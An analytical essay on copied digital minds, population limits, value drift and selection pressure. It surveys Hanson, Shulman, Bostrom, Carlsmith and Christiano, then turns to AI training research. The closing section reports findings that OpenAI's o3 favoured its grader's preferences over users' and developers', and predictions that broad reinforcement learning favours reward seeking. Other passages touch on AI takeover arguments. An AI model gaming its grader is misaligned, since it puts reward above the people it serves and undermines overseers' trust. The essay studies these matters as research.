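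But contracts don't limit population. When an investor and a new copy agree on terms, both expect to gain, and the people whose wages fall aren't parties to the deal. In the earlier basic income example, one lineage took 99 percent of the fund without stealing anything or breaking a contract. Property rights do protect an owner who lives on her own wealth, as in Shulman's case of separate endowments. To limit the number of minds, every major jurisdiction would also have to forbid some deals that both parties want. Hanson wasn't trying to limit population, since he regards additional lives worth living as a benefit.

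In the 2008 comments, Shulman suggested that largely selfish humans who could strike a deal would want to avoid Hanson's scenario. Hanson answered that anyone who can save some capital would gain enormously from unrestrained em growth. A government run for the benefit of investors might therefore refuse a treaty even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly. Shulman's best reply is probably his argument about the Alices, because investors gain only if the ems let them keep their capital.

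### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi treats the problem more generally. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might stop such pressure:

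- **World government.** It could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad long-run effects. It might grow out of voluntary agreements or come about through conquest. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar jump could take a country from 15 percent to 95 percent.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They watched each other and needed no outside authority.
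- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a society can ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands could do so until farmers had ships that could reach them.

Shulman's singleton could meet the first condition, and his joint teams could meet the second if the governments stayed separate. Copying is harder to police than fishing in Alanya, where everyone could see a boat in the wrong place. A defensive advantage would let a country keep its own limit but would not help copied minds elsewhere.

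Assadi also gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and a takeover by AI:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of these a 50 percent chance should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5 percent chance. To get that bound below 1 percent with three equal numbers, she would have to put each at about 21 percent. But the bound applies only if one of the three conditions is necessary, and an evolutionary future might not bring subsistence wages.

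### Verification today

Work on verifying agreements about AI suggests that inspecting known data centres is easier than finding hidden ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance fairly soon, but countries could probably get around the technical ones until there is much more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now but says it takes too much labour to be continuous. Shulman's copied inspectors would remove that constraint. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced AI chips have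 no known owner, and that satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 of them. Shulman's podcast estimate implies that each chip could do the work of roughly ten human researchers, so a site of about that size could do the work of about 100,000. Its workforce could not keep doubling without more chips, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cautions that its methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

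Governments would also have to want such an agreement. In September 2026, Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump had rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced AI, on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

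## Would competition change what copied minds value?

A limit on copying controls the number of minds but not their values. If those values change, later generations may see no reason to keep the limit, or they may keep it but fill the permitted places with lives the founders would have found bleak. A change in values is called value drift if nobody chose the result, and it can happen through experience, alteration or selection.

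Copied minds' values may drift through experience. A copy of Hanson's contract lawyer who spends ten years on shipping disputes may come to care about different things from one who went into family law. Developers, or ems themselves, may also alter a mind to gain an advantage. A firm that edits the lawyer so that she never gets bored may find that she has also lost interest in her paintings. Selection can spread some values without changing those of any individual. If one lawyer spends her spare income on more copies and another spends hers on holidays, indifference to holidays becomes more common.

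Shulman's method of returning copies to a saved state prevents only the changes in values that come from experience. A firm that prefers an edited version of a lawyer will save that version and copy it. Resets also don't affect how many copies each lineage runs, and they help the fastest-growing lineage pass on its values unchanged.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that one lineage starts as 1 in 1,000 of the population and grows 1 percent more per generation than the rest. After n generations its share is

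share = 1.01ⁿ ÷ (1.01ⁿ + 999)

| Generations | Lineage's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 12.7% |
| 750 | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% |

The population's values are now almost entirely those of one lineage, although no copy ever changed its values. If a generation lasts a week, this shift takes about 19 years, and the lineage is barely 1 percent of the population for nearly the first five years.

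A cap on total numbers doesn't prevent this, because the formula is about shares. Shulman's minimum endowment shifts the advantage to lineages that save, since nobody can multiply without wealth. If one lineage's wealth grows 1 percent faster per step than everyone else's, its share of all wealth rises from a thousandth to 95 percent in the same 1,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts and that it comes from the lineage's values. But an em who loves holidays could work just as hard for now and take her holidays later. Much of the disagreement about selection is over whether minds can put off what they value in this way.

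### What competition might favour

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two outcomes that selection might produce. In the first, ems find it cheaper to hire mental skills than to keep their own. An em gives up arithmetic because a specialised module does it better, then hires a module to put her thoughts into words, and finally one to run her personal life. Ems who keep all their faculties lose ground because they do for themselves what others buy more cheaply. The economy could end up full of intricate and very capable systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon.

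In the second, minds stay conscious but do dull work without a break, because humour, friendship and art no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom considered whether play might survive as a way to show off, as the peacock's tail does. He doubted it, because copies don't need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, as lenders today check a borrower's bank statements rather than their Rolex.

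Bostrom wanted to show that past progress gives little reason to trust evolution with the future, not to predict either outcome. One reason to doubt the bleaker scenarios is that mental modules may have to fit each other so closely that they only work in bundles about the size of a human mind. Another is Hanson's remark that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. That remark is relevant at least while ems remain close to their originals, but it is weaker evidence once engineers can take minds apart.

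Bostrom argued that checking every copy against the original would not be enough, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. These people are the 1 in 1,000 in the calculation. He preferred to change the economic incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. In the calculation, a tax that cut the lineage's advantage from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would keep the lineage below 0.3 percent of the population after 1,000 generations. The lineage would still reach about 95 percent after 10,000, so the tax has to remove the advantage completely.

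Bostrom thought that only a singleton could keep up such a policy. A smaller power would face the same pressure from rivals as a country that limits copying, and might give in before it had fallen behind. He also didn't expect property rights to be enough, which is where he differs most from Hanson. Powerful agents might steal from others or get governments to favour them. Even if they didn't, a million people could all want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, but each leave it to the others to pay.

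Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had already worked out what selection might do in space. Colonies around stars send out "seeds" to found new colonies, and since nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, the first seed to arrive gets it. Suppose that each colony at the frontier founds two more on average. Some colonists could accept slower multiplication in return for faster travel, and their descendants would pull ahead. This goes on until there is nothing left to trade away. At the frontier,

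seeds launched per colony ÷ seeds needed for one to survive = 1

so a colony that turns its resources into a million seeds can expect just one of them to succeed. Colonists who want to stay and enjoy their star still exist, but not at the frontier.

The result depends on colonists having varied values, on colonies being free to act on them, and on the process running for a very long time. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether the process would run that long. If ships can make very long jumps, settling the universe takes few generations, and selection has little time to work. Over ten generations, the lineage in the example would grow from 0.1 percent to only 0.11 percent.

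Shulman himself objected that colonists who want happy lives can travel almost as fast as colonists who want only to spread. They can race to the most distant reachable galaxies first and use the resources for happy lives afterwards, provided they still want such lives when they arrive. The instructions to do so might add a billionth to the data a probe has to carry. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies out of reach, so a tiny difference in speed never has time to matter. Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who competed as hard as the rest until the race was over, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience.

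### Have values always drifted?

Hanson's model describes harsh selection, but he doesn't conclude that people should stop their descendants from changing. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) disputed a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his paraphrase, they say a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want once it is powerful and outside that training, and that most things it could want would lead it to kill us. They also expect such minds to contain little joy.

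Hanson objects that this argument also applies to human descendants. They too will change through selection and training, and nobody can predict what they will want. If unpredictability is a reason to prevent powerful AI, it is a reason to prevent any large group of changed descendants. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training predicts nothing, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. He thinks there might be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

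Some people told Hanson that AI is different because its values might change faster. He answered that culture changes human values quickly too, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the pace of events for the minds concerned. That answer seems hasty, because existing humans live at the speed of clock time, which is why Caplan doubted that they could keep their property for long.

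The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to earlier versions of Hanson's argument. Hanson expects AIs to resemble humans because they will have to fit into human jobs, and expects law and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks both claims need more argument. An AI can do a human job without having human values, and laws against killing or robbing humans may not restrain AIs once they have most of the hard power.

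Carlsmith takes the point about human drift more seriously, but draws a different conclusion. If, even without AI, future people would come to have values that we would find horrifying after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to keep our values Greek. Carlsmith answers that any being is glad to have the values it has, including one that wants to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle might be, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reflection has driven most moral change, so he can't easily rely on that answer.

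Hanson has compared shaping future values to brainwashing. Carlsmith thinks Hanson confuses changing a person with affecting which people come to exist, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about control. Hanson has shown that value drift would be a problem even without AI, but not that it would be harmless. The control he objects to also comes in degrees. A law against building minds that hate humans controls descendants far less than an attempt to determine all their opinions.

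### Competing now and deciding later

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to limit value drift without stopping competition. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they work out what they want, but they would have to give up anything that might bring an advantage later, including economic growth. Under his proposal, AIs compete for them instead, earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping them safe, while Alice and Bob think and talk at a human pace. Once they decide what they want, they tell the AIs what to do with the gains.

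This is Shulman's plan for patient colonists, applied on Earth. It needs AIs that faithfully serve Alice and Bob, and Christiano sees other difficulties even with such AIs. Talking to people helps Alice think, but it also lets rivals manipulate her. She and Bob would both agree to treat the loser well while neither knows who will win, but if they talk slowly and their AIs compete quickly, one of them may win before they reach that agreement.

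Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected that competition may be what has kept human thinking sound. He argued that the habits of argument that came out of the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because others adopted them to keep up. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as clothing fashions do. Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 percent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He saw little evidence that societies get stuck permanently, but he agreed that competition is a useful check and suggested keeping milder forms of it, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

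Nobody has a good way to test these guesses. Hanson's recent essays on cultural drift are closer to Dai's side. He argues that the world once had many small cultures, and that those with harmful norms tended to fail. He says today's few very large cultures change quickly and face little selection, so bad norms can last. If he is right, a society that shut out competition to protect its values could lose them anyway.

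Christiano's plan might also put Alice's AI at a competitive disadvantage. Her AI will design its own successors, and it has to check that each new design still serves her. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks. If checking slows growth by 1 percent per generation, careless AIs that start as 1 in 1,000 of the population will make up about 95 percent of it after 1,000 generations. But a completely careless lineage wouldn't win either, because its members would have nothing in common to pass on. Competition might therefore favour minds that keep their values fairly stable but not perfectly so. How much this matters depends on how much the checks end up slowing growth.

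### How a society could preserve its values

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could make it possible to preserve values very reliably. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have thought about a new case. A society that could emulate minds could save the founders' minds and ask them. If emulation weren't available, it could save AIs designed to give mostly clear answers about situations nobody had foreseen.

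Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose each bit of a saved mind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. If the archive keeps three independent copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error in a given bit falls to about 1 in 330,000, and with seven copies to about 1 in 29 billion. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

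A saved mind protects well against drift through experience, since later events don't affect it. It can also help with alteration, because a society can ask the original whether an edited version still has the right values. Selection is harder to deal with, because if another lineage is growing 1 percent faster, the founders can recognise the danger, but only an institution with power over that lineage can act on it. Lock-in across a whole civilisation therefore needs something close to Bostrom's singleton. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a web version of the paper, lists reverence for a particular religion and democratic decisions among the things lock-in could preserve.

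### Evidence from training AI models

No one can yet observe competing lineages of ems, but researchers can measure how traits spread while a developer trains an AI model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and training makes those that score well more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the average level of any trait then follows the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection:

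change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs]

Here s is an answer's score for how strongly it shows the trait, w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less common, and Δs is any change in that answer's score. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait become more common, and E is an average.

The equation also applies to lineages if we replace answers with minds. The first term is then selection, and the second covers experience and alteration. In the earlier calculation, the second term is zero. The first term adds about 0.001 percentage points to the lineage's share in the first generation, but about 0.25 points per generation once the lineage is half the population.

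Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that was learning arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The model was rewarded only for correct answers. They measured how strongly a wrong suggestion swayed the model's answers, and the equation closely matched how this changed during training. In a simpler artificial setting, traits that tended to accompany good answers spread even though the reward did not depend on them.

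Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave the same result.

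The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, followed their grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with those of users or developers. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

These experiments bear most directly on alteration, since developers make the next version of a mind by training it. Soubki and colleagues found that a developer who rewards only correct answers may also get other traits. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* adds evidence that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's attitudes, even after filtering meant to remove them.

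Training experiments reveal much less about which lineages would win in a market. In training, one model's possible answers compete, and a developer decides what to reward. Among copied minds, success would depend on customers and the price of hardware, and no experiment has shown which values would do best under those conditions. Developers do have some choice about the values a lineage starts with. OpenAI found that training aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. But if that training makes a model even slightly less profitable, a developer whose copies earn only subsistence may not be able to afford it.
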